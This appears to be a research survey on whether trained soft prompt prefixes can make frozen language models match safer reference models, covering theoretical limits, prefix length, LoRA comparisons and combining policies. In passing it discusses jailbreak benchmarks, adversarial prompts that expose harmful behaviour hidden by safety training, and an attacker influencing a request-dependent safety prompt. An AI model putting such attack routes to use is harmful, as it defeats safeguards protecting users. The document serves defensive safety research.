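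A few real tosses make a poor prompt for this. One head and five tails bring the prediction to 2/8, or 0.25, but three heads in a row would then raise it to 5/11, or 0.45. A prompt of 1,000 tosses with 200 heads would hold the prediction close to 0.2 for a long time. Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 prompts of six real tosses and none was good enough, but six trained vectors matched the ideal predictor. These were ordinary input-level prefixes, the kind the safety studies use, and they apparently carried far more evidence than six tosses can.

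#### Two coins

For the second target, someone secretly picks one of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and tosses it repeatedly. Each head multiplies the odds that it is the 0.8 coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. The right predictions differ from Laplace's rule as follows:

| Tosses so far | Two-coin predictor | Original predictor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 |
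| 3 heads | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 10 heads | Just under 0.80 | 11/12, or 0.92 |
| 10 heads, then 5 tails | Just under 0.80 | 11/17, or 0.65 |

The two predictors nearly agree at first. After ten heads, the two-coin predictor puts almost all its probability on one coin and its prediction stops changing, while the original predictor still gives some probability to coins with a bias of 0.95.

A prompt of real tosses can't fix this. Starting with two heads and two tails would bring the prediction after ten more heads down to 13/16, or 0.81, which is about right. But it would also lower the prediction after one head to 4/7, or 0.57, when it should be 0.68.

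The model's belief starts out flat across all biases, and each toss multiplies it by a curve that can't split it into separate peaks. (The prior and the likelihood are log-concave, so the posterior is too.) No sequence of tosses can therefore produce the belief the two-coin predictor needs, which has separate peaks at 0.2 and 0.8.

The proof applies to prefixes made of tosses, so it doesn't cover trained vectors. In the experiments, prefixes of six and of 25 trained vectors both improved the predictions but fell short of the ideal. Training all the weights or a LoRA adapter reached the ideal.

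The pretrained model was trained on coins with biases near 0.2 and 0.8, but it had no way to rule out the biases in between. This limit differs from the one in the counting task, and in principle it could affect a model that has every skill it needs.

#### How far the coin result carries

This limit may not generalise well to language models. Genewein and colleagues point out that it disappears if the pretraining distribution has a gap. If the model had seen only coins with biases below 1/3 or above 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would have left it with two peaks in its distribution over biases. Text comes from many distinct kinds of source, and little of it falls between, say, a court judgment and a recipe, so a language model's prior probably has many gaps.

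They describe a second limit, for tasks that differ substantially from everything in pretraining. A coin bias the model hasn't seen wouldn't count. They concede that it is hard to say what would count for a large model, because nobody can fully describe its training data and it can carry out sophisticated procedures from its context.

One of their own results counts against the strong version of the view. They put trained vectors in front of a transformer with random weights, and its predictions came close to the ideal for the two-coin task, though they got worse quickly beyond 50 tosses, the length used in tuning. A random network has no learned behaviour to call up, so soft prefixes can evidently make a network compute things that nobody trained it to compute, at least in simple cases.

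### Pairs that no prefix can fit

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) construct two inputs to a one-layer transformer that end in the same token but begin with different ones. They choose a target output at the last position for each input and prove that no single prefix, whatever its length, produces both targets.

The proof is easiest to see as geometry. Because the last token is the same in both inputs, the prefix contributes the same average vector, Q, to both. Only the weight on Q can differ. Each new attention output therefore lies on the line segment between the old output and Q. This means that Q has to lie on the ray that runs from the first old output through the first target, and also on the ray from the second old output through the second target. In a space with many dimensions, two rays rarely meet. (The layer processes the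 result further, so the theorem also needs an assumption that only a few attention outputs lead to each final output.)

In experiments with ten-dimensional vectors, lengthening the prefix reduced the error only up to a certain length. Fine-tuning the layer's feed-forward weights, or adding a small LoRA adapter to them, reduced the error almost to zero.

The proof applies to chat models only in the first layer. The software ends every request with the same marker before the model answers, so in that layer the prefix contributes the same vector at the marker for every request. From the second layer on, the vector at the marker already contains information about the request. Wang and colleagues list extending the proof to several layers as an open problem.

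For deeper models, a theorem shows that the whole transformer is invertible if every attention block and feed-forward block reacts only weakly to changes in its input, which is a strict condition. Two different inputs can then never produce exactly the same output vectors. A patched model could still answer two harmful requests with the same refusal, because different output vectors can make the same token the most likely one. The condition also depends on the size of the prefix vectors. When Wang and colleagues tuned a prompt for LLaMA-7B, its norm kept growing until the loss levelled off, so trained prefixes may become too large for the theorem to apply.

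### How much a prompt can store

Wang and colleagues also show that for any one-layer transformer there is a set of n examples that takes at least n prompt vectors to memorise, as long as n is smaller than the model's width. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, extend this to transformers of any depth. The number of input-output pairs a prompt can make a model memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length divided by the length of a pair. Beyond a certain number of pairs, which depends on the model and on how large the prompt's vectors may be, the share of possible answer sets that any prompt can produce falls exponentially as pairs are added, however long the prompt is.

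These bounds apply to arbitrary pairs, such as a list of names and telephone numbers. Refusing a thousand harmful requests is much easier, because one rule covers them all and the answer is always about the same. The bounds would matter for a safety policy made up of unrelated exceptions, for example a list of several thousand banned product codes.

Written prompts have tighter limits. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove three results about prompts made of real tokens:

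- Finding the best written prompt for a task is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Even deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete, including for a task with one question and one answer.
- Written prompts of reasonable length are incomplete. For some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can give every possible set of answers just by changing the prompt.
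- A prompt much shorter than the task usually can't rescue a model that fails without it. A prompt much longer than the task tends to take over, so that the model gives the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token. Prompts whose length is in proportion to the task can avoid both problems.

A trained prefix has room for far more information than a written prompt of the same length. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a written prompt of fifty tokens can carry at most about 750 bits. Fifty trained vectors stored at 16 bits per number have room for about 3.3 million bits, though a model can use only some of that room. When Petrov and colleagues tried every token in LLaMA-7B's vocabulary as a one-token prompt, they got 24,426 different completions. When they instead adjusted a single trained vector, even a non-exhaustive search found 46,812 different ten-token outputs.

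If a good written safety prompt could replace a trained prefix, the theory gives no reason to prefer the prefix. But the single-coin experiment shows that a trained prefix can succeed where every written prompt of the same length fails.

### Proofs that a prefix can do anything

Other theorems seem to show the opposite. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any required accuracy, some transformer can approximate every reasonably smooth sequence-to-sequence function by changing only the prompt. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt.

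The two sets of results are compatible. Universality theorems usually show that there exists some transformer that can be prompted to do anything, while the limits are on what prompts can make a given transformer do. A safety prefix is in the second situation, because it has to work with an existing transformer.

The special transformers are also very different from trained ones. The construction of Wang and colleagues rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, lists every possible function between grid points, and uses the prompt to select one. If an input consists of two numbers, each rounded to one of ten values, there are 100 possible inputs, 100 possible outputs and 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ functions. Selecting one takes a prompt of 200 entries, rounded in the same way. For inputs of ten numbers, it takes 100 billion entries. Inputs to Llama-2-7B are much larger than that, since each token is represented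 by 4,096 numbers.

Later work improves on this in some respects. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), also by Petrov, Torr and Bibi, shows that a much smaller model, with one attention head and a prefix, can approximate any continuous function. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) notes in its survey of the field that, for functions on whole sequences, the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the sequence's length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) reduces the number of prompt tokens, but only by giving the transformer's first layer a special activation function. Meyer and colleagues calculated that another published construction would need a prompt length of more than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise just two input-output pairs.

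#### Random weights

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) is the most serious challenge to this view because its result doesn't rely on chosen weights. It shows that a one-layer attention network with random weights can almost always approximate any function in a broad class, given the right soft prompt.

Their prompt is a table of examples. Each vector encodes a sample point xₖ and the function's value there, yₖ. When a query x arrives, the scores come out so that attention favours the nearest sample points, and the network's output is close to

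Σₖ yₖ exp(−‖x − xₖ‖²/2h²) / Σₖ exp(−‖x − xₖ‖²/2h²),

where h sets how quickly the influence of a sample point fades with distance. This is a standard statistical method called kernel regression. The network doesn't need to know anything about the function, because the prompt contains the answers.

Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), explains how the same researchers could prove both a limit and a universality theorem. A prefix never has to change how the content attends to itself, because it can get any function it needs from how the content attends to the prefix.

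Hsu and Lai's assumptions are still hard for a safety prefix to meet. The input is a single token, so the network never has to relate one word of a request to another. The prompt also has to grow as the required accuracy rises. If inputs vary in two independent directions, halving the error bound takes about four times as many prompt vectors, and with ten directions it takes about 64 times as many. Requests to a chatbot vary in far more than ten directions, but a safety prefix has only fifty or a hundred vectors.

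### From the theorems to safety

None of these theorems is about safety, and none describes a full-size language model with a prefix of realistic length, so any conclusion about safety prefixes drawn from them is an inference.

Refusing looks like a clear case of calling up an existing behaviour, because pretrained models readily continue a refusal. A model that sometimes writes toxic text can also easily write polite text. If the theoretical view is right, the targets in both safety studies are about as easy as any for a prefix to achieve, so the studies' good results don't count against that view.

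Knowing when to refuse is a separate skill from refusing. A guard may recognise a new drug by its street name, or a harmful request in a language that the base model handles poorly. If nothing inside the base model distinguishes such a request from a harmless one, the prefix has nothing to connect to the refusal. The prefix could store a few street names itself, but probably not thousands. This problem should be worse for the small models that Alfarra and colleagues want to protect, since they have fewer skills to call up.

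A policy can be new without needing new skills. Suppose a pharmacy wants its assistant to discuss doses, but to refuse if a dose is too high for the body weight the customer mentioned earlier. No model has been trained on exactly that rule, but a capable one can already find the weight, do the arithmetic and refuse. A prefix has learned a similar task, sorting and then adding 1. Skills that are new to a large model may be rare, and the theory gives no way to list them in advance.

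It is less clear whether a prefix can produce subtle policies. A reference model might answer part of a question, leave out one step and explain why, but only in certain contexts. The base model can probably do each of these things. But the two-coin experiment shows that a prefix can fail even when the model has all the parts, if the target needs a combination of beliefs that the model can't reach from its prompt. Whether this happens with real safety policies is unknown. A related practical question is whether one prefix can hold several policies.

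If a prefix can't teach new behaviour, it can't destroy old skills either. Supporters of the theory see this as an advantage over full fine-tuning, which can make a model forget things. But the harmful behaviour stays in the model too. Petrov and colleagues argue that this is true of safety-trained models in general. If prompts can only call up what is already there, the success of adversarial prompts means that safety training has hidden the harmful behaviour without removing it. A frozen base model clearly still has the harmful behaviour, because nobody has changed its weights.

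When a safety prefix fails to match its reference, the theory alone is not enough to tell why. The base model may lack a skill, the prefix may be too short, or the optimiser may have failed to find a prefix that works. The counting experiment suggests that training a LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters on the same data could narrow down the cause. If the adapter learned the policy and the prefix didn't, even from several starting points and at greater lengths, the most likely explanation would be a limit of prefixes themselves.

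## Whether the size of the prefix limits the match

When a patched model falls short of its reference, the prefix may have too few parameters. Training longer prefixes and measuring whether the patched model gets closer to the reference would test this directly. Wingate and colleagues ran this test for an easier target, the same model reading a written prompt. The length tests on safety prefixes measured only how safe the patched model became, and a model can become safer while matching its reference less well.

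### Compressing a written prompt

Wingate and colleagues sampled prompts with a median length of 274 words from the Pile, a large collection of text. The KL divergence between GPT-2 with the prefix and GPT-2 with the full prompt fell steadily as the prefix got longer. At each prefix length, it was about the same for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

The longer prefixes mostly added detail. In one test, Wingate and colleagues compressed a paragraph about Frank and Cindy, two bakers in Paris who love travelling, and asked GPT-2 questions about it. As the prefix got shorter, accuracy fell faster on specific questions, such as which continent the couple had not visited, than on general ones, such as what they love to do.

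In another test, they added the words "Now repeat the text:" after the compressed paragraph and measured the probability of each word in the original. With 64 vectors, GPT-2 could still recover the names, the bakers' trade, the city and the love of travel. With a single vector, it recovered little beyond "Frank" and "France".

#### Why the shortest prefixes reduced toxicity most

Wingate and colleagues then used compressed prompts to make GPT-2's text less toxic. They wrote one prompt of about 900 tokens full of insults and slurs and another full of kind sentences, and compressed each of them. To choose the next token, their method runs the model three times: with no prompt, with the kind prompt and with the toxic one. It multiplies each token's ordinary probability by

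[ p₊ / (p₊ + p₋) ]^ω

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here p₊ and p₋ are the token's probabilities after the kind and toxic prompts, and ω sets the strength of the effect. Suppose a polite word has p₊ = 0.02 and p₋ = 0.01, and an insult has the reverse. Their ratios are 2/3 and 1/3, so with ω = 10 the polite word gains a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, over the insult.

On 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, prefixes of one, two or four vectors copied the original prompts worst but often gave the lowest toxicity, with no extra loss of fluency.

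Both results can hold because the decoding method depends only on the ratio between two probabilities. If both compressed prompts made a certain word half as likely as the originals did, the KL divergence would rise but the ratio would stay the same. Keeping more detail can even make the steering worse. If the long toxic prompt mentioned football, the method would steer the text away from football as well as from insults. Wingate and colleagues suggest that the shortest prefixes learn only the toxicity and so steer better, though they say the result is not well understood.

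A safety prefix serves a different purpose, since it sits in front of the model that writes the answer. But the experiment still suggests that tests of prefix length can mislead if they measure only safety, because the worst copies often reduced toxicity the most.

### Longer safety prefixes

Arif and colleagues trained toxicity patches of three lengths for Llama-2-7B. Toxicity here is the average score of the worst continuation, and the reference model scores 0.31.

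| Vectors | Trainable numbers | Toxicity | Compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.78 | 0.47 higher |
| 10 | 40,960 | 0.28 | 0.03 lower |
| 50 | 204,800 | 0.24 | 0.07 lower |
| 100 | 409,600 | 0.14 | 0.17 lower |

Ten vectors provide most of the reduction and already make the model slightly safer than its reference. Longer prefixes make it safer still, so on this measure the ten-vector prefix matches the reference most closely of the three and the hundred-vector prefix least closely.

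The size of the prefix also doesn't limit the fifty-vector patch to 0.24. When Arif and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 0.3, a fifty-vector patch reached 0.12, slightly better than the hundred-vector patch in the length test.

The differences between lengths may also be partly chance. Fifty-vector patches on this model have reported toxicity scores of 0.23 and 0.41 (toxic rates of 12.5% and 43%), a larger difference in score than the one between 10 and 100 vectors. Arif and colleagues report nearly equal scores for two random seeds (0.247 and 0.252). However, the unpatched model's score also changed with the seed, so the seed controls at least the sampling of continuations, and the paper doesn't mention retraining the patch.

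Alfarra and colleagues trained prefixes of 10, 50, 150 and 200 vectors for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, in addition to their usual 100. The longer the prefix, the safer the model was on HarmBench and on Detect-Jailbreak, a collection of requests written to get around safety training. They chose 100 as a compromise because each extra vector adds computation.

In their case, a higher safety score brings the model closer to its target on harmful requests, because the guarded system blocks almost all unsafe answers. But they measured refusals of harmless requests only at the usual prefix length, so it is unknown whether longer prefixes copy the guarded system better on those requests.

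The training loss would be more informative than the safety score, because it measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the guarded system's. Alfarra and colleagues plotted it for prefixes of 10, 100 and 200 vectors, but only to show how quickly training levels off. Comparing the final KL loss across prefix sizes on new prompts, both harmful and harmless, would come close to showing whether the size of the prefix limits the match.

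#### When longer prefixes do worse

A longer prefix doesn't always make a model safer. In *The Safety Reminder* (2025), lengthening a soft prompt for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, first improved the model's defence against jailbreaks and then weakened it. The model's general usefulness fell gradually as the prompt grew.

This decline must come from training rather than a lack of capacity, because a long prefix could imitate a shorter one very closely if its extra vectors received almost no attention. Training may fail to find a good long prefix, or it may overfit the training examples.

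The number of parameters a task needs also depends on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-7B to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by changing 13 parameters (26 bytes). The paper argues that supervised training needs more parameters because a model has to absorb much more information to reproduce somebody else's text than to learn which of its own answers are correct.

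If the same holds for safety, a few vectors may be enough to make a model refuse, while the match with the reference model's full range of answers keeps improving as the prefix gets longer. This would fit the compression results of Wingate and colleagues, but no one seems to have tested it on a safety prefix.

### Comparing prefixes with LoRA and steering vectors

Arif and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the same preference data and in the same two stages as their toxicity patch. The last row of the table adds the hundred-vector patch from their length test.

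| Trained component | Trainable numbers | Final toxicity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 0.21 | 73.08% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 0.24 | 69.23% |
| Patch, 50 vectors | 0.2 million | 0.24 | 69.23% |
| Patch, 100 vectors | 0.4 million | 0.14 | about 82% |

The rank-1 adapter needed twelve times as many parameters to match the fifty-vector patch, and the rank-16 adapter needed almost 200 times as many to lower toxicity by a further 0.03. LoRA also did better when Arif and colleagues trained on only 20% or 50% of the data. They conclude that LoRA is the better choice if only toxicity matters.

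The paper's own length test weakens that conclusion. The hundred-vector patch had much lower toxicity than the rank-16 adapter, with about a hundredth of its parameters. LoRA might also improve with different settings, but these figures give no evidence that adding parameters reliably makes a model safer.

Alfarra and colleagues compared a prefix of a hundred vectors with LoRA adapters of matching size, training both with the TV-DiSP loss at seven learning rates from 0.0006 to 0.003. The prefix scored higher on HarmBench at every learning rate for both the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models, sometimes by more than 20%, though LoRA still improved on the base model.

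The steering vectors did worse than the prefix. They made the 1-billion-parameter model slightly safer and the 3-billion-parameter model less safe. Alfarra and colleagues conclude that steering vectors lack the capacity for this task. They may be right, but the comparison is uneven. The steering vector had a hundredth of the prefix's parameters and acted only after layer 13, which is near the end of the 16-layer smaller model and about halfway through the 28-layer larger one. Trying other layers, or several at once, would show whether the problem was capacity or position.

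#### Do the two studies conflict?

The LoRA results are more consistent than they seem, because both studies found that a prefix achieves more per trained parameter. LoRA matched or slightly outperformed the prefix in Arif and colleagues' study, where it had at least twelve times as many trained parameters. Alfarra and colleagues found that LoRA did worse than the prefix when both had the same number.

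The equal budget probably put LoRA at a disadvantage in another way, by restricting where it could act. The ranks that Alfarra and colleagues report fit adapters on just one square attention matrix per layer:

| Model | Prefix, 100 vectors | LoRA on one matrix per layer | LoRA on every matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B, rank 3 | 204,800 | 196,608 | about 2.1 million |
| Llama 3 3B, rank 2 | 307,200 | 344,064 | about 3.0 million |

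The parameter counts in Arif and colleagues' study match adapters on every weight matrix in the layers. If these reconstructions are right, the two studies tested quite different kinds of LoRA. A rank-1 adapter on half the matrices might do better than a rank-3 adapter on one matrix per layer, even with a similar number of parameters.

The learning rate may matter as much as the size of the prefix. Prefixes often need high rates. Wingate and colleagues started at 0.1, and Arif and colleagues used 0.003 for the first stage of their toxicity patch. A common choice for LoRA is around 0.0002, which is lower than any rate Alfarra and colleagues tried.

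A third study, *Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025), got the opposite result. It compared a trained system prompt with a rank-16 LoRA adapter on five models. LoRA had the larger refusal gap (the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones) on all five. But the learning rates for the trained prompt were at most 0.0001, a thirtieth of the rate Arif and colleagues used. With the trained prompt, Llama-3.1-8B refused exactly as many requests of each kind as it did with the written prompt, which suggests that training had changed very little.

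The training objectives differ too. Half of the TV-DiSP objective concerns one fixed refusal sentence, which is an easy target for a prefix, while the toxicity patch has to change the tone of free text. None of the studies varies placement, learning rate and objective separately, so we can't tell from them which component is better at a given size.

*Cartridges* (2025) trains layer-wise prefixes and LoRA adapters of several sizes to store the contents of documents. It compares them at equal memory, testing each on questions about the documents and on unrelated questions. To test whether size limits the match, a safety version could tune the learning rate separately for each prefix and adapter, then measure each one's distance from the reference model on harmful and harmless requests.

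### Several policies in one prefix

One policy may simply be too easy to reveal the limits of a short prefix. Arif and colleagues therefore tried to make Llama-2-7B less toxic, less gender-biased and better at refusing harmful requests, all at once. They compared three ways to combine patches:

- Averaging takes separately trained patches and averages their numbers, position by position.
- Stacking freezes the first patch and trains a second one behind it, so two policies take up 100 vectors.
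- Sequential training takes the fifty vectors that have learned one policy and trains them further on the next.

Stacking and sequential training can include replay, which mixes examples of the earlier policy into the later training so that the model is less likely to forget that policy. For two policies, half the examples came from replay.

The toxicity patch alone had a toxic rate of 43%. The combined patches did worse:

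| Method | Toxic rate, two policies | Toxic rate, three policies | Safe answers to harmful requests, three policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Averaging | 100% | 99% | 8% |
| Stacking | 83% | 93% | 100% |
| Sequential training | 58% | 85% | 94% |

The toxicity patch lowered the toxic rate by 57 percentage points. After sequential training on gender bias, 42 points of that improvement remained, and only 15 remained after training on refusals as well. Each time, the most recently learned policy did well, but learning it weakened the first.

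Bias also fell with stacking and with sequential training, but those figures are hard to interpret. In every one of these results, the share of gendered sentences equals the difference between the probabilities of male and female words, which is very unlikely for such different quantities. Someone may have entered a combined score in both columns.

#### Why the combinations fail

Averaging fails because the same position can have different roles in different prefixes. Suppose one prefix contains the vectors a and b in that order, and another contains them in the order b, a. Their average is (a + b)/2 at both positions, so neither position holds an original vector. The separately trained patches also started from different written instructions, which makes a useful average even less likely.

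The failure of stacking is more surprising, because the first patch stays frozen and there are twice as many parameters. Each position attends only to earlier ones, so adding a second patch after the first doesn't change the internal vectors the model computes for the first. Removing the second patch should therefore restore the 43% toxic rate.

The second patch changes how the request and the answer respond to the first. Suppose a word in the request gives half its attention to the first patch and half to the text. If a second patch with the same total attention score is added, each of the three gets a third, so the first patch has less influence on that word. The second patch may also push in a different direction.

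Wingate and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they joined two compressed prompts, each 32 vectors long, without further training. One made GPT-2 write negative film reviews and the other made it write about cats. Each test used 100 completions.

| Prompt | Negative reviews | Mentions of cats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% |
| Negative only, compressed | 94% | 0% |
| Cats only, compressed | 31% | 69% |
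| Both, compressed | 76% | 23% |
| Both, written out in full | 65% | 50% |

Both effects weakened, but neither disappeared. The full written prompts also interfered with each other, so some of the interference comes from asking for two things at once and would occur without compression.

Arif and colleagues' tables don't support their conclusion that simple concatenation can combine specialist patches into one that covers several risks. Stacking, the method closest to concatenation, left a toxic rate of 83% with two policies and 93% with three, even though the later patches had been trained alongside the earlier ones.

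Replay helped less than they suggest. With two policies, the toxic rate after sequential training was 58% with or without replay, so replay preserved no more of the protection against toxicity. It did lower the bias score from 0.09 to 0.03 and make the text more fluent, roughly halving perplexity on the toxicity prompts from 15.5 to 7.5.

#### Too little capacity, or forgetting?

Sequential training can overwrite a good solution even if a single prefix could satisfy all the policies, so these results don't show that fifty vectors are too few for three policies. The stacked patches had 150 vectors for three policies and still lost almost all the protection against toxicity, so extra parameters alone don't solve the problem.

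A better test of capacity would be to train prefixes of several lengths, each on all three policies from the start. If fifty vectors worked, the failures above would be due to the order of training. If only 150 worked, capacity would be the more likely explanation. If no length worked, it might be that no fixed prefix can produce the required combination, as in the two-coin experiment. It would also help to train a LoRA adapter on the same three policies in the same order, because adapters can forget earlier training too.

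Either way, the result is discouraging for someone maintaining a deployed model. The main attraction of patching is that they can add a new patch for each newly discovered problem, but so far each new patch has weakened the earlier ones.

### A different prefix for each request

If one fixed prefix has to serve too many purposes, a system can instead compute a suitable prefix for each request. *HiRoute* does this with a small library of trained prompts. One shared prompt covers all risky requests, and four others cover cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence.

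A small trained network, the router, takes the frozen model's final-layer vectors for the request as input. If it classifies the request as harmless, the base model answers without any safety prompt. Otherwise the router scores the four categories, and the system averages their prompts in proportion to the scores. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would give weights of 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. The system adds this average and the shared prompt to the request.

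Chen, Zhao and their co-workers on *HiRoute* first tested the shared prompt and the mixture of category prompts separately, on requests from outside the training data:

| Prompt | Mistral-7B, safe answers | Helpfulness | Zephyr-7B, safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | – | 62.7% | – |
| One shared prompt | 91.5% | 5.3 | 93.0% | 6.1 |
| Mixture of category prompts | 71.0% | 7.4 | 72.5% | 7.2 |

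The helpfulness score covers only safe answers. The shared prompt was much safer, but it mostly produced generic refusals. The mixture more often explained the risk or offered a lawful alternative. This suggests that a fixed prefix can learn when to refuse more easily than what to say instead, although the two versions were also trained on different data.

Averaging works better here than it did for Arif and colleagues' patches, probably because the category prompts were trained with averaging already in place. Still, *HiRoute* suggests that unfamiliar requests spread the weights over several categories, which weakens each prompt's effect.

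Skipping the safety prompt helps faithfulness because, whenever the router classifies a request as harmless, the system's answers have exactly the same distribution as the base model's. A fixed prefix is present on every request, so it must be trained not to change the answers to harmless ones.

#### Generating the whole prefix

Sysformer, by Sharma and colleagues, goes further and generates every vector anew. It passes the embeddings of a written system prompt through two trained blocks. In each block, the prompt's vectors first exchange information through attention, then take in information from the user's request. The result has as many vectors as the original prompt, and the frozen model reads it before the request.

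Training rewards answering harmful requests with a fixed refusal and harmless ones with a helpful answer. Optional terms keep the new vectors close to the original prompt and help separate the model's internal vectors for the two kinds of request.

Sharma and colleagues tested it on 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests from JailbreakBench. The harmless requests are deliberately borderline, such as one for a story about a secretary who extorts money from a chief executive. The table gives the refusal gap in percentage points.

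| Model | Written prompt | Fixed trained prompt | Fixed trained suffix | Sysformer | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 27 | 33 | 50 | 77 | 73 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30 | 43 | 57 | 83 | 87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 70 | 60 | 93 | 87 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7 | 13 | 50 | 70 | 43 |
| Mistral-7B | 70 | 73 | 60 | 90 | 77 |

Sysformer beat the fixed prompt on all five models and LoRA on four, though it led LoRA on Zephyr-7B by only one request. The clearest benefit was on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused 70% of the harmless requests with the fixed prompt and 7% with Sysformer, while its refusals of harmful requests fell only from 100% to 90%.

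It is less clear that the gain comes from adapting the prefix to the request. The fixed prompt was probably undertrained, and Sysformer has far more parameters, although the prefix it produces is short. Sharma and colleagues say Sysformer's parameter count grows in proportion to the number of blocks, the number of attention heads and the square of the model's width. For two blocks, four heads and a width of 4,096, that product is about 134 million, more than 600 times the size of a fifty-vector prefix and over three times that of the rank-16 adapter in the toxicity experiment. A fair test would include an equally large network that produces the same prefix for every request.

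The trained suffix offers some evidence that adaptation itself helps. It has only five vectors, which are the same for every request, but they come after the request, so the model can combine them with the request in its later layers. The model's internal vectors for a fixed prefix never depend on the request. The suffix had a larger refusal gap than the fixed prompt on three models and a smaller one on the other two, so position may matter more than length in some models. Neither Arif and colleagues nor Alfarra and colleagues tried putting their vectors after the request.

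Generated prefixes can also carry much more detail than a safety policy needs. In one experiment, *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) trains a network to read a document and write the equivalent of a 20-token layer-wise prefix for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model could then retrieve a fact hidden in a document of up to 8,000 tokens with near-perfect accuracy. The network splits long documents into chunks of 1,024 tokens, so a long document may get more than one prefix. Still, Wingate and colleagues lost this kind of specific detail when they compressed a paragraph heavily.

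Neither *HiRoute* nor Sysformer is designed to copy a reference model, so their results don't show whether an adaptive prefix would match one more closely. Alfarra and colleagues' losses could train Sysformer on a guarded system with little modification. But its extra network would use some of the memory that a phone saves by dropping the guard, and Sharma and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to influence the safety prompt if it depends on the request.

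## Whether the prefix copies the reference or only its refusals

Both safety studies describe the goal as matching two whole distributions, but neither measured how closely a trained prefix achieves this. Their published scores allow a partial check. If a patched model and its reference clearly differ on any score, the copy is imperfect. Equal scores are weaker evidence of a good copy, because very different models can get the same score.

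### Toxic text

Neither patched model matched its reference's rate of toxic output on the main toxicity test. The patched Llama-2-7B wrote something toxic for 12.5% of openings, compared with 46.7% for its reference. The patched Llama-3-8B did so for 45.8%, compared with 35.8% for its reference.

The Llama-3 gap is only 12 openings out of 120, and some of it could be chance, though the test with five continuations showed a gap in the same direction. The Llama-2 result may not be typical either, since another toxicity patch for that model had a toxic rate of 43%, close to the reference's 46.7%.

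The direction of the mismatch also depends on the test. On the ATTAQ prompts, the patched Llama-3-8B had about half the toxic rate of its reference.

The toxic rate is so strict that it makes the differences look larger than they are. If all openings were equally likely to draw toxic text, the shares of toxic continuations would be roughly as follows:

| Base model | Alone | Patched | Reference |
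|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 18% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Aya-23-8B | 13% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

By this estimate, which is based only on toxicity, every patched model is much closer to its reference than to its base model. Arif and colleagues also measured perplexity and the repetition of three-word sequences. Both were higher in the patched model's text than in the reference's, on both datasets and for all three models.

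### References from other model families

If a prefix copies its reference, changing the reference should change the result. Arif and colleagues trained patches for three base models, using each of the three detoxified models as the reference. The table gives toxic rates with five continuations per opening, and each column heading includes that reference's own rate.

| Base model | Aya-23 reference (7.5%) | Llama-3 reference (17.5%) | Llama-2 reference (26.7%) |
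|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 1.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.3% | 5.0% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.3% | 23.3% | 20.0% |

A patched model's rate depends more on its base model than on the reference. Patched versions of Aya-23 stayed below 5% whichever reference they learned from, and patched versions of Llama-3 stayed near 20%. Averaged over the three base models, the rate rises only from 9.4% with the safest reference to 13.9% with the most toxic, although the references' own rates range from 7.5% to 26.7%. The base models' rates before patching can't explain the differences between their patched versions, since they are all between 86% and 93%.

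Arif and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently safe model can serve as the reference. The table supports this, but it also suggests that the patches learn to be less toxic in general and pick up little of the particular reference's behaviour. This is probably partly because the training pairs in the second stage use only each reference's least toxic answers, which hides most of the difference between a fairly safe reference and a very safe one.

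Studies that train a model's weights also find that a safer teacher doesn't reliably produce a safer student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that the safety gap varied across teacher-student pairs and wasn't directly proportional to model size or capability.

A student can match the teacher's safety score and still differ from the teacher in ways the score doesn't measure. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, the teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, a model that learned safety during pretraining, and the students started from a standard model of the same size. The table gives average attack success rates on four sets of harmful requests, before and after each model was trained on school mathematics. The teacher's row is for the version that had the same later safety training as the students.

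| Model | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM-1.7B (teacher) | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Student trained on its own text | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| Student trained on the teacher's text | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Standard model with ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% |

Before the mathematics training, both students looked like near-perfect copies of the teacher. Afterwards, one was about six times as likely as the teacher to comply with a harmful request, and the other was about nineteen times as likely.

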